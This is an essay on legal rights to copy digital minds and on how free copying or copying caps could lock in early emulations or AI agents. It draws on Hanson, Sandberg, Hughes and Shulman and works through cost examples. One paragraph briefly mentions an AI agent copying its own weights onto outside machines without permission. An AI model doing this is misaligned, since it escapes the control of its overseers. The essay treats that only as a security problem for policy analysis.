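# Copying rights for early digital minds and the risk of first-mover lock-in

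## What copying a digital mind means, and who might be shut out

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be an emulation (also called an "upload" or "em"), which reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to act as that person would, or an AI agent advanced enough to act for itself. The term does not assume that the software is conscious, though some writers use it more narrowly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), for example, reserves it for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The wider definition is more useful for questions about jobs, elections and property, since software can take over a profession whether or not it feels anything.

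Raising and training a human surgeon takes about three decades, and a second one takes just as long. Once one good digital surgeon exists, its owner can immediately make as many copies as there are free machines to run them. Whoever has the first good digital minds might therefore fill most jobs, or most of an electorate, with copies before competitors arrive. Limits on copying are one proposed remedy, but they could backfire by freezing the distribution of jobs or votes when the early arrivals hold nearly all of them.

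### What a copy contains and what it costs

An AI agent is a set of files. The largest holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Others hold the agent's instructions and its memory, such as notes on a client or a half-finished program. A firm that copies only the weights gets a new worker with the same skills but no knowledge of the current job. If it also copies the memory, the new worker can continue from the middle of the task. The file for an emulation would be a saved brain state, recording which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and what each was doing when the state was saved.

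An instance is one running copy of a digital mind. Two instances of the same file start out identical, then diverge as they meet different clients and remember different things. They still belong to the same lineage, which is all the instances descended from one scan or one trained model.

Training happens once, before copying. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that both emulations and advanced AI agents would take vastly more computation to develop than to run, so their creators could profit by selling the services of many copies.

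*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). The number of workers this equals depends on how many tokens make up one person's working day. Based on the speed of human thought, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, which would make 80 million workers. Based on what GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length, it is between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, which would make 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do, so the figure does not mean 7 million lost jobs. The estimate is also more than a year old and probably low by now. Epoch AI also estimated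 that an hour's worth of debugging cost $50 to $100 for a human engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5.

Human emulations would need far more computing power than GPT-5 workers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the needs of one human-scale model at 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. Epoch AI took OpenAI's capacity for running models to be around 10²⁵ operations a day, or roughly 10²⁰ a second. At those figures, the hardware that could run millions of GPT-5 workers would run about a dozen human emulations. But Epoch AI also cites a much lower requirement for a human brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would allow about 100,000. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. If only a dozen emulations could run, data centres would be scarce and their owners would decide which minds run at all, whereas if 100,000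 could run, copies from a single good scan could staff a profession.

### Where brain emulation stands

As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the latest broad survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the outputs of the original, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

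To build an emulation, researchers would record a living brain at work, map its wiring, and then fit a computer model to both sets of data. Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. After death, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and trace each neuron from one to the next. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Proofreaders fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

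The fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, is the largest animal brain with a running model of nearly every neuron, and that model is basic. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation was "likely a few decades" away. Some larger simulations cover parts of brains. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. A mouse has some 70 million neurons in all, and the team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, so it does not reproduce any particular mouse. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the biggest wiring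 map by neuron count in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, but it is not a running simulation, and they write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, declared on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and his *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) reported "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later the company published a more measured account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual body walked using controllers that engineers had trained to imitate a walking fly, and a handful of the brain model's neurons steered it. Learning, hunger and other internal states were largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that such a body can make almost any signal look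 like fly behaviour. It proposed a stricter test, under which software is a generic model unless it carries the memories or synaptic weights of an individual. After the September map prompted many hobby projects, including a fly that appeared to play a video game, Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, also concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells.

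The Carboncopies test also matters for copying rights, because a person has a special claim over copies of a mind only if the software holds something of that person. No existing brain model meets that condition. Plans for a human "digital twin" are at an early stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November on a proposed brain model. Scientists plan to collect its training data over five years but have not yet done so, and there are doubts about the model's feasibility.

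AI agents, by contrast, are already at work, and their owners copy them freely. Researchers ran around 950 agents for a single search of a DNA database in 2026, according to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as needing only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Any rule on copying would apply first to fleets like this. The 67 experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 also expected machine-learning systems to come before brain emulations, and expected companies to lead production, mostly in a few powerful countries such as the United States and China. The questions were about conscious systems, and the sample leaned towards people who already take the subject seriously, but the forecast about producers matches today's AI industry.

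### Who could hold the right to copy

A copying right is the legal power to make and run more instances of a digital mind. For today's agents, the firm that owns the trained weights holds this right in practice. It keeps the weights on its own machines and decides how many instances to start. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can also make and run instances.

The law could place the right to copy elsewhere, and a story in Bradley and Saad helps show what would change. In 2080, a fictional company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It makes many copies of her for testing and later sells her services to the public, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes. It also trains her to be strongly averse to copying herself.

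Giving the copying right to the person scanned seems natural for an emulation of one individual, who could reasonably object to strangers running a thousand versions of her. But with present methods the scan happens after death, so she would have to decide in advance or leave the decision to her heirs. Emma has thousands of sources, and if each volunteer had a veto, one refusal would stop every copy.

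Giving the right to copy to the instance itself treats copying somewhat like having children. Each new instance would hold the same right, so the population could grow alarmingly fast. If every instance copied itself once per round, one would become more than a million after twenty rounds, and only a shortage of machines would stop the growth. Emma's case suggests that the right could also go unused. If a company trained an instance to dread copying itself, the instance would never use its right, and the company would still decide how many instances there were.

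The state could hold the right and issue copying permits, each for a set number of instances or amount of compute (computing power, measurable in chips or operations per second). The government may run digital minds of its own, in its army or tax office for example, which would give it the same interest as any other early owner in keeping rivals small, so it might not issue permits impartially. Mixed arrangements are also possible, such as allowing a firm to copy a mind only with the consent of the person scanned.

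All of these arrangements concern an owner or other lawful holder making more copies. An agent that copies its own weights onto outside machines without permission is a separate problem of security. A cap can bind a company because authorities can find and penalize it, but a cap alone does little against a runaway copy whose operator nobody can find.

### Lock-in, and three ways to cap copies

First-mover lock-in is a lasting advantage that comes from being early and that later entrants cannot overcome, even if they are as good and as cheap as the incumbent. The incumbent is the person, firm, state or lineage that already has digital minds in use. A firm does not have lock-in if it keeps its customers because its agents do better work, or if it leads for two years and then loses to a rival.

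Early digital minds could shut later ones out of markets by gaining experience first. Epoch AI notes that millions of digital workers could learn on the job in parallel and pool what they learn. A later agent of equal talent would start without that knowledge, and would struggle to acquire it while the incumbent's copies held all the jobs where it could be learned. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy in which copies of a few early uploads do most of the work.

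Votes work differently because elections decide the rules. If the law gave every instance a vote, anyone who could afford enough machines could create a majority of voters, who could then decide who may make copies next. No country has such a law. The third arena is control of resources or force. An owner with enough chips, energy or digital soldiers can refuse to sell to newcomers or threaten them, and even an able latecomer has no customers or voters to appeal to. An advantage in one arena can lead to an advantage in another, as when an owner uses profits to buy chips.

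Limits on copying come in three basic forms. A total cap limits the number of instances in a jurisdiction. A country might allow ten million, for example, whoever owns them. A lineage cap limits how many copies of any one scan or model can run, say to 50,000. A holdings cap limits the share of instances, permits or computing power that one owner may control, perhaps to a fifth.

In a hypothetical market with a total cap of ten million instances, one firm already runs nine million instances of its agent when a rival releases one that is just as good. The rival can run at most one million, however many customers would like to switch, unless the incumbent gives up some of its places. The cap itself causes this lockout, because without it the rival could at least have bought more machines.

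The lineage cap would cut the incumbent's agent back to 50,000 instances and leave room for other models. But if the law counted each variant of a model as a new lineage, the firm could train 200 variants and fill all ten million places with them. A holdings cap of one fifth would prevent this by limiting the firm to two million instances, however many models it owns. Five firms could still fill the market between them, all running the same model under licence. No single owner would dominate, but there would be no work for a different mind of equal ability or for a sixth firm.

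The size of a cap on copying matters less than what it counts, who already holds the places when it takes effect, and whether those places ever become available. The practical question for any limit is whether it lets in latecomers who would otherwise have stayed out or protects those already there.

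## Hanson's first uploads: how free copying could favour the earliest minds

The idea that a few early minds could take nearly all the jobs goes back to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He worked it out over Christmas 1993, as a first-year graduate student who had already spent nine years in AI research. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) supposes that scientists learn to copy a brain into a computer before anyone can write software of equal intelligence. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding what it does, and Hanson thought neuroscientists might do the same with a brain once they had a good model of its smallest parts. Human skill would still be worth paying for in such a world, and it could be duplicated cheaply.

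AI is arriving before uploads, and the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected uploads, if they ever come, to arrive in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board). Hanson's economic argument still mostly holds, because it requires only workers who can replace people and be copied cheaply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same reasoning about wages to AI workers, but treats the fall in wages as less certain in the short run, since new technology could make labour more productive and keep wages up for a while.

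### One willing lawyer

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy will start with nothing. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends mainly on whether a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is comfortably above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy has to borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

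The copy can then make the same decision, and so can its copies. As they multiply they compete for the same work, and the wage falls towards the lowest income at which any of them would still make another copy. Many other lawyers won't work for that little and lose their jobs. The market ends up with more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of one woman. The outcome would be much the same even if most uploads found this reasoning repellent and refused to copy themselves. A few willing uploads would be enough, provided they could not agree to keep wages up. Hanson noted, however, that a family of copies might limit its numbers to control prices.

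A lineage could also spread into trades it had never practised. An investor could lend a copy the money to learn accountancy, for example, if accountants' wages were high enough to repay the cost of training. Hanson expected uploads to take over physical work later, since early uploads would lack good bodies, and he thought a large family of copies might do badly in trades that need a variety of ideas. He thought sameness could even help in contract law, because many standardized workers can build a reputation together.

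Taking over a profession would not make the copies rich, because each would earn little and much of the gain would go to the people who own the machines or lent the money. Econlib (2016) compares the ems to rank-and-file workers and the humans to shareholders, and argues that nobody would normally say the workers dominate. The lawyer's scruples also do not apply to an AI agent, and its owner can profitably add copies as long as each one earns more than it costs.

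### When latecomers lose

The argument so far implies that cheap and willing workers have the advantage, whether they upload early or late. If scans were cheap, an equally willing lawyer who uploaded ten years after the first could compete with her equally. Hanson described two situations in which the later lawyer could not, even if she were just as good.

In one scenario, scanning a brain costs far more than copying an upload. An employer who needs another thousand lawyers will then buy a thousand copies of an existing upload, and has little reason to pay for a new scan. At today's prices, mapping a single human brain would cost trillions of dollars, so scanning would have to become vastly cheaper before latecomers could be uploaded at all.

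In the other scenario, computers are so cheap by the time uploading works that even the earliest uploads run very fast and gain experience before others arrive. If an upload cost $10,000 a year to run at human speed, and a hundred times as much to run a hundred times faster, its owner could spend $1 million to give one trainee a century of practice before a rival arrived twelve months later. Every copy of the trainee would share that experience. Early uploads would also have a track record, which matters to a cautious employer. In either scenario, Hanson wrote, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

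Which situation occurs depends on which technology arrives last. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simple model of this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He drew random values for the computing power an emulation would need, the project's budget, the growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. He ran 100,000 scenarios and checked how many emulations $1 million would run on the day the first one worked. Computing power arrived last in 56% of scenarios, and $1 million then bought one emulation at most. Neuroscience came last in 35% and scanning in 8%. In these cases, computing power had often grown well beyond what one emulation needed, and $1 million typically bought up to a thousand emulations, or billions in extreme runs.

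Sandberg also warned that when scanning comes last, a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations, which is close to what Hanson describes. The percentages are uncertain. Sandberg described the inputs as largely his own guesses, and with a different set of historical data on computing costs, hardware came last in only 32% of cases. But the percentages suggest that Hanson's few dozen originals are one of several possible outcomes. If uploading arrives while computers are still barely adequate, the first uploads will be slow and expensive, and others will have time to follow.

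### What a newcomer has to pay

Hanson later broke the wage for any job into three parts, in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. With many ems available, he expected competition to push the wage down to:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payoff needed to bring in a second competitor

The hardware cost is the price of renting and running a computer for one copy.

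Suppose that training an upload for some profession costs $100 million and running one copy for a year costs $10,000. For an incumbent with a million copies, training adds $100 per copy, so its average cost is $10,100 per worker. For an entrant with 10,000 copies, training adds $10,000 per copy, so its average cost is $20,000. If the going rate is $15,000 a year, the incumbent makes $4.9 billion that year and the entrant loses $50 million, even though their workers are equally good.

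The entrant could try to lower its average cost by selling more copies. At a price of $15,000 it would break even with 20,000 copies, and with 100,000 its average cost would be $11,000, only 9% above the incumbent's. But the incumbent has already spent its training money, so it can respond to a rival by cutting its price to just over $10,000 and still cover its running costs. An investor who foresees this will not put up the $100 million. The last part of Hanson's formula allows for this by keeping the wage far enough above running costs to make a second competitor worthwhile.

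Counting only one year exaggerates the entrant's disadvantage. If the skills stay useful for ten years, the entrant's 10,000 copies spread the training cost over 100,000 years of work, and their average cost per year of work falls to $11,000, against $10,010 for the incumbent. The example also assumes that a late scan is no better than an early one. If an entrant had 100,000 copies and each did 10% more work than an incumbent copy, it would pay $10,000 in the first year for the work one incumbent copy does, less than the incumbent's $10,100. Training might also get cheaper. If it cost $10 million instead of $100 million, the entrant with 10,000 copies would have an average cost of $11,000 in its first year.

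Newcomers also have an opening in small trades. If a speciality needs only 10,000 workers, even a lineage that dominates contract law can spread the cost of training for it over no more than 10,000 copies, the same as a newcomer. However, the example understates the incumbent's advantage because it leaves out the price of the entrant's scan and everything the incumbent's copies learn on the job. A cap of 10,000 copies per lineage would remove the gap by raising the incumbent's cost to $20,000 as well, which would be fair to the entrant but would make customers pay more.

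Hanson gives the fullest version of the forecast in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls a lineage of uploads a "clan". He expected that once a thousand people had been scanned, and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds were available, wages in almost every job would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware. A fairly small number of originals would therefore be enough to make wages competitive, but work would remain concentrated because most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, puts the possible size of a clan in the billions or even trillions.

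Hanson also expected the leading clans to know one another well and to discriminate against less common ones. A newcomer could therefore match the incumbents on skill and price and still lose the job because nobody had worked with her clan before, a barrier that the cost example leaves out.

Other parts of the same forecast point towards turnover. Hanson thought minds grow inflexible with age, so an em could compete for only a few centuries of its own experience. The typical em in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and at that speed three centuries pass in less than four months. The clan could start again from an earlier backup, but it would have to pay for training again, at the same time as a new entrant. Hanson expected the first scans to be of people at the height of their careers, and later ones to be of young people who were better at learning. If he was right,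 the first few dozen could lose their early advantage.

AI agents differ most from uploads on this point. Human brains do not get much better from one decade to the next, so the latecomer in Hanson's story can at best be somewhat more talented than the incumbent. A new AI model can be far better than the last one, which makes it harder for any one model to keep its position, although the same company may own both.

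### Delay, bans and taxes

Hanson expected politicians to consider banning uploads or restricting their copying, but he thought delaying the technology would make the early advantage worse. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so when the first uploads arrived, copies would be cheaper and run faster. That would give the first few people to upload a bigger lead and make the change more sudden. On this view, anyone who wants a fair start should try to speed the technology up.

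Suppose, in the cost example, that a ban lasts long enough for the price of hardware to halve five times, from $10,000 per copy-year to about $312. The ban's effect depends on whether training also gets cheaper during that time.

| | Incumbent, 1,000,000 copies | Entrant, 10,000 copies | Entrant's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $10,100 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Only hardware gets cheaper | $412 | $10,312 | 25 |
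| Hardware and training get cheaper | $316 | $625 | 2 |

Without a delay, the entrant could catch up by offering workers twice as productive as the incumbent's. If only hardware gets cheaper during a delay, its workers would have to be 25 times as productive. But if training costs fall as fast as hardware costs, the entrant is no worse off than it would be without the delay. The price of a scan matters in the same way as training costs, because a small lineage also has to spread it over few copies.

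Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a ban that stops work on uploading while the rest of the computer industry continues. It is much weaker against a cap on copies, because scanning and training could keep getting cheaper under a cap. Uploads arriving late also doesn't cause trouble by itself. In Sandberg's model, late uploads tended to be those that had been waiting for hardware, and they had no spare computing power.

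Hanson's other objection to bans applies equally to caps. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would allow what the others forbade. In the io9 interview, he said that the em economy might double every month and that the few places that welcomed it would soon dominate the world. At that rate, an economy a thousandth the size of its neighbour's would overtake it in about ten months if the neighbour's did not grow. A country that capped copying on its own might protect its latecomers from local incumbents but still lose to foreign incumbents.

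If voters insisted on doing something, Hanson preferred a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise be worse off. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than with no uploads. He also thought most people could be better off without any tax if they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lent to uploads, because their gains on those assets would exceed their lost wages. He admitted that many people would not diversify in time and would later want politicians to fix the mistake.

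Hanson himself raised two difficulties with the tax. In a footnote he pointed out that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, since groups that live apart and feel mistreated are the ones that rebel.

The tax would also do little for a latecomer. A charge of $1,000 per copy would raise the incumbent's cost to $11,100 and the entrant's to $21,000, leaving the $9,900 gap unchanged. A tax that rose with the size of the lineage would narrow the gap, but Hanson did not propose one. His tax was meant to compensate displaced workers, most of whom would never be uploads.

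### Hughes and the cost of enforcement

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), calling Hanson's future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes (2007) debated the essay by email over two months in 2006, in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hanson complained that he had predicted only that some uploads would have many more copies than others, not that a few would be very rich. He said he had started from a lightly regulated world because it was the easiest case to analyse, and that this did not mean he opposed regulation.

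Hughes doubted that most people would feel safe in a world where their labour was worthless and their security depended on owning shares. He wanted a basic income and redistribution from rich to poor, and he favoured strong regulation to slow the change if it came as fast as Hanson expected. Hanson asked him who the poor would be. If each copy counts as a person, the poor are the copies who work for almost nothing, but if each lineage counts as one person, the most copied lineage is rich. Hughes agreed that this was a serious problem. He had no settled answer, but suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

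Hughes was firmer about copying. He thought that people who do not yet exist have no right to exist, and that the right to reproduce must be weighed against other rights, so control over the number of uploads "would make perfect sense". He also wanted limits on working hours, collective bargaining, and a rule that every upload spend at least 30% of its computing time on its own enrichment.

Hanson replied that high upload wages would require population controls far more "Draconian" than China's. The only way to keep wages far above the cost of making an upload, he argued, was to prevent most uploads from existing. To also stop the most willing workers from crowding out everyone else, the law would have to severely limit copies of each individual. He counted the lives that would never happen as a real loss, because he thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living. Hughes accepted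 the economic part of this, comparing it to the laws that sent children to school instead of the fields, which reduced the economic incentive to have children.

To show how hard it would be to enforce higher wages for uploads, Hanson imagined an upload called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year per upload, and the law has raised the wage to $100 a year. If Smith obeys the law, his workers cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, they cost him $10,000 a year plus whatever it takes to hide the computers, and none of them is likely to complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to look inside every machine that can run an upload efficiently, or accurately estimate how many people each product takes to make. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages to more than ten times their free-market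 level.

Hanson's example concerns a minimum wage, and a lineage cap would usually create a smaller temptation to cheat. Smith could still hire as many workers as he liked, but after reaching his own limit he would have to hire from other lineages. If competition among a thousand originals brings wages to within four times hardware costs, as *The Age of Em* predicts, hiding his own copies would save him at most three quarters of the wage bill, compared with up to 99% in Hanson's example. That is still enough to tempt a dishonest employer. A cap would be most needed if there were only a few dozen originals, but it would also be hardest to enforce then, because the other lineages could charge much more.

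Hughes thought that better surveillance technology would make enforcement affordable. He said he broke the speed limit every day on his drive to work in Connecticut but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take far too many police. A tracker in every car would make enforcement cheap, and the public could then decide whether it really wanted the limit. He wanted the same kind of democratic choice about uploads, though he conceded that democracies can spend enormous sums on law enforcement and damage their own liberties in the process. He and Hanson agreed completely that a rule on upload wages would need global governance, because it would fail if some countries became "free wage zones".

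Hanson had not changed his mind by 2016. In *The Age of Em* he accepted that many legal regimes might govern copying, and he listed laws against it among the variations on his main scenario. He wrote that strong global coordination could keep ems from filling every job that paid a few times their hardware cost, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

### Starting sooner, with more people

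Other policies are meant to widen the field of early uploads without restricting copying. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) is mainly about catastrophe and conflict between states, but its suggestions are also relevant to lock-in. It concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This agrees with Hanson's argument about delay. While hardware is expensive, it makes up most of the cost of every worker, so the incumbent's saving on training matters less.

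Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, though less firmly, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. Many different people could then start at once when the models finally worked, because their scans would already exist. Sandberg's own model suggests a problem with this. Computers may improve quickly between the scanning and the neuroscience breakthrough, which may come suddenly after years of apparent failure. The first day would then bring more originals, but also cheap, fast hardware on which any of them could multiply. Whether that would be better for latecomers depends on how many people had a scan on file and who owned the files.

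One objection to speeding up brain research, set out in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, is that researchers can't produce a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would give AI researchers dangerous new capabilities. On that view, a faster programme might never produce the wide range of human uploads it was meant to produce, because it would strengthen AI systems developed before them.

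Their third proposal was open software. If anyone could use the programs that turn a scan into a running mind, the first laboratory to succeed could not shut out rivals by keeping its methods secret. Entering the market would be easier, but newcomers would still have to pay for scans, training and machines.

Eckersley and Sandberg said this advice depends on computer security. If owners can reliably keep others from using their processors, open emulation software looks safer than closed. If processor time is easy to steal, openness may be more dangerous, and emulation itself may be more likely to destabilize relations between states. They tentatively leaned towards expecting security to hold.

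Hanson warned of a related danger in 1994. If pirates stole a single copy of an upload, he wrote, millions of enslaved copies might end up running in hiding. Such theft would also wreck the market for everyone else, because a pirate who runs a stolen copy of a lawyer on stolen machine time pays for neither training nor hardware. An honest newcomer cannot match the pirate's prices, however good her scan is.

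## Shulman's copy groups: why an owner may limit its own copies

Piracy would also hurt whoever had trained the best digital mind. If anyone could copy it, its wage would fall to the cost of hardware, and its owner would never recover the cost of training it. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, thought a certain kind of copy could solve this without help from the law.

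In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations in which every member would sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Members could limit how many copies they make of themselves to keep their price high. If he is right, an early lineage may want copies to be scarce, and a legal limit on copying may give it what it would have chosen anyway.

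### What deletion makes possible

People work worse when they are tired, bored or distracted, and do no work while asleep. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment, let it finish, delete it and give the machine to the next fresh copy. If the task needed background reading, one copy would do it and the owner would then save that copy's state. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson put the saving from such short-lived copies at a factor of two or three, and noted that they lose the chance to learn from their work.

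Shulman expected more from experiments in training. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods, test them all, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some discoveries would work on any mind, but rivals could not use those that worked only on the mind the owner had experimented on. A lineage that became 5% more productive every month would be 80% more productive after a year, and it would keep that lead over a rival that started a year later and improved at the same pace.

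These methods work only if the copies don't resist. Shulman thought some people would accept deletion because of what they believe about survival. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer favoured the view that she dies. Somebody who thinks she survives might regard being deleted and replaced with a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. An owner could pick such people to scan, test the loyalty of a saved state exhaustively, and delete each copy before experience changed its values.

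Shulman also made the argument about intelligent software in general, in an Oxford talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Companies that run AI agents already start and stop instances whenever they like, so they don't need to find unusually selfless ones.

A small advantage could be enough to take over an unregulated market. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year, competition has pushed the wage down to that level, and a new group of copies does 10% more work per machine. Its copies earn $11,000 each, so the group can pay up to that much for a machine. Ordinary copies can't match that, so they stop running. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily become most of the population. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) raises a similar concern about present technology, that one AI agent with a much better reputation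 than its competitors could monopolize a labour market because it can work in many jobs at once.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that Shulman had overstated what shared values achieve. He observed that strong loyalty, in both nature and human organizations, is common on a small scale but rare on a large one. The parts of one brain have more closely matched aims than the members of a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. Even minds that want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. Keeping their values identical also has a drawback, because different parts of a large system need to adapt to different conditions.

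Shulman saw a weakness in restarting every worker from a single saved mind. If one copy spends a year on tax law and another spends it on shipping contracts, there may be no way to merge what they have learned. The group would then have to use a single generalist, which might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. Before copying itself, an em could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its machine. Hanson expected short-lived copies to do most of the work in an em economy, and to see their end as losing a memory rather than dying. He and Shulman agreed that huge numbers of copies might accept deletion, but Hanson doubted that this required devotion to a group.

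He conceded that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained em, and that they would find it a little easier to coordinate, but he saw no reason for that to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. This is a good answer to the idea that one group would end up running civilization, but it does little to rule out groups limiting their own copying. Contract lawyers would only have to coordinate among themselves to limit their supply. An AI company could limit its copies even more easily, since its agents run only when it starts them.

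### Fewer copies at a higher price

Shulman argued that a group that copied itself as fast as it could would drive its own wage down to the cost of hardware and have nothing left to pay for research experiments. Patents and copyright might stop outsiders from copying the group, but he expected piracy to be more tempting than it has ever been with software, because emulated labour would make up far more of a firm's costs. A group with stable shared values, he wrote, "could refrain from excess reproduction" and earn the maximum profit without using the courts.

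The following example, which ignores training costs, shows how many copies such a group would make. Suppose that hardware costs $10,000 a year per copy and that the annual wage for one kind of digital worker is:

wage = $50,000 − ($0.04 × number of copies in use)

If anyone may run copies, people will keep adding them until the wage falls to the $10,000 cost of hardware, which happens at 1,000,000 copies. A single owner would stop at 500,000, where the wage is $30,000 and each copy brings in $20,000 more than its hardware costs, for a total of $10 billion a year. One more copy would also earn about $30,000, but it would cut the wage of the other 500,000 by four cents each, or $20,000 in all. The owner's revenue would rise by only $10,000, just enough to cover the extra hardware. Further copies would lose the owner money, although customers would still pay much more for them than they cost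 to run.

With free entry, the work is worth $20 billion a year more to customers than they pay for it. With a single owner, that falls to $5 billion. Of the $15 billion that customers lose, $10 billion goes to the owner and the other $5 billion is lost because less work gets done.

Ordinary workers would find such a limit hard to keep, because anyone who secretly ran one extra copy of herself would make $20,000 a year at the expense of all the others. Shared values matter to Shulman's argument because group members who have them would not want to cheat. An AI company that keeps its model on its own machines doesn't have the problem of cheating unless someone steals the model.

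The owner also needs a large enough advantage over rivals to support the high price. If its copies do only 10% more work per machine, rivals can match the work of one copy for $11,000. The owner must then charge slightly less than that and run about 975,000 copies, for a profit of about $975 million. It takes over the whole market but hardly restricts the supply. The owner could charge the full $30,000 only if its copies did at least three times as much work per machine as the best alternative, or if something else, such as the cost of training, kept rivals out.

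### Who gains from a total cap

A government might limit this kind of worker to 500,000 instances to protect people's jobs, or to leave room for latecomers. If it gave all the permits to the incumbent for free, the incumbent would run the same number of copies at the same price as before, but its position would be safer, because a rival with an equally good mind could no longer enter the market and undercut it.

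The government could auction the permits instead. Each one lets its holder earn $20,000 a year above the cost of hardware, so bidders would pay up to $20,000 for a one-year permit. If bidding is competitive, the $10 billion goes to the public.

| | Copies | Wage | Owners' profit | Public revenue | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 | $20 billion |
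| Single owner, no cap | 500,000 | $30,000 | $10 billion | 0 | $5 billion |
| Cap, free permits to the incumbent | 500,000 | $30,000 | $10 billion | 0 | $5 billion |
| Cap, competitive auction | 500,000 | $30,000 | 0 | $10 billion | $5 billion |

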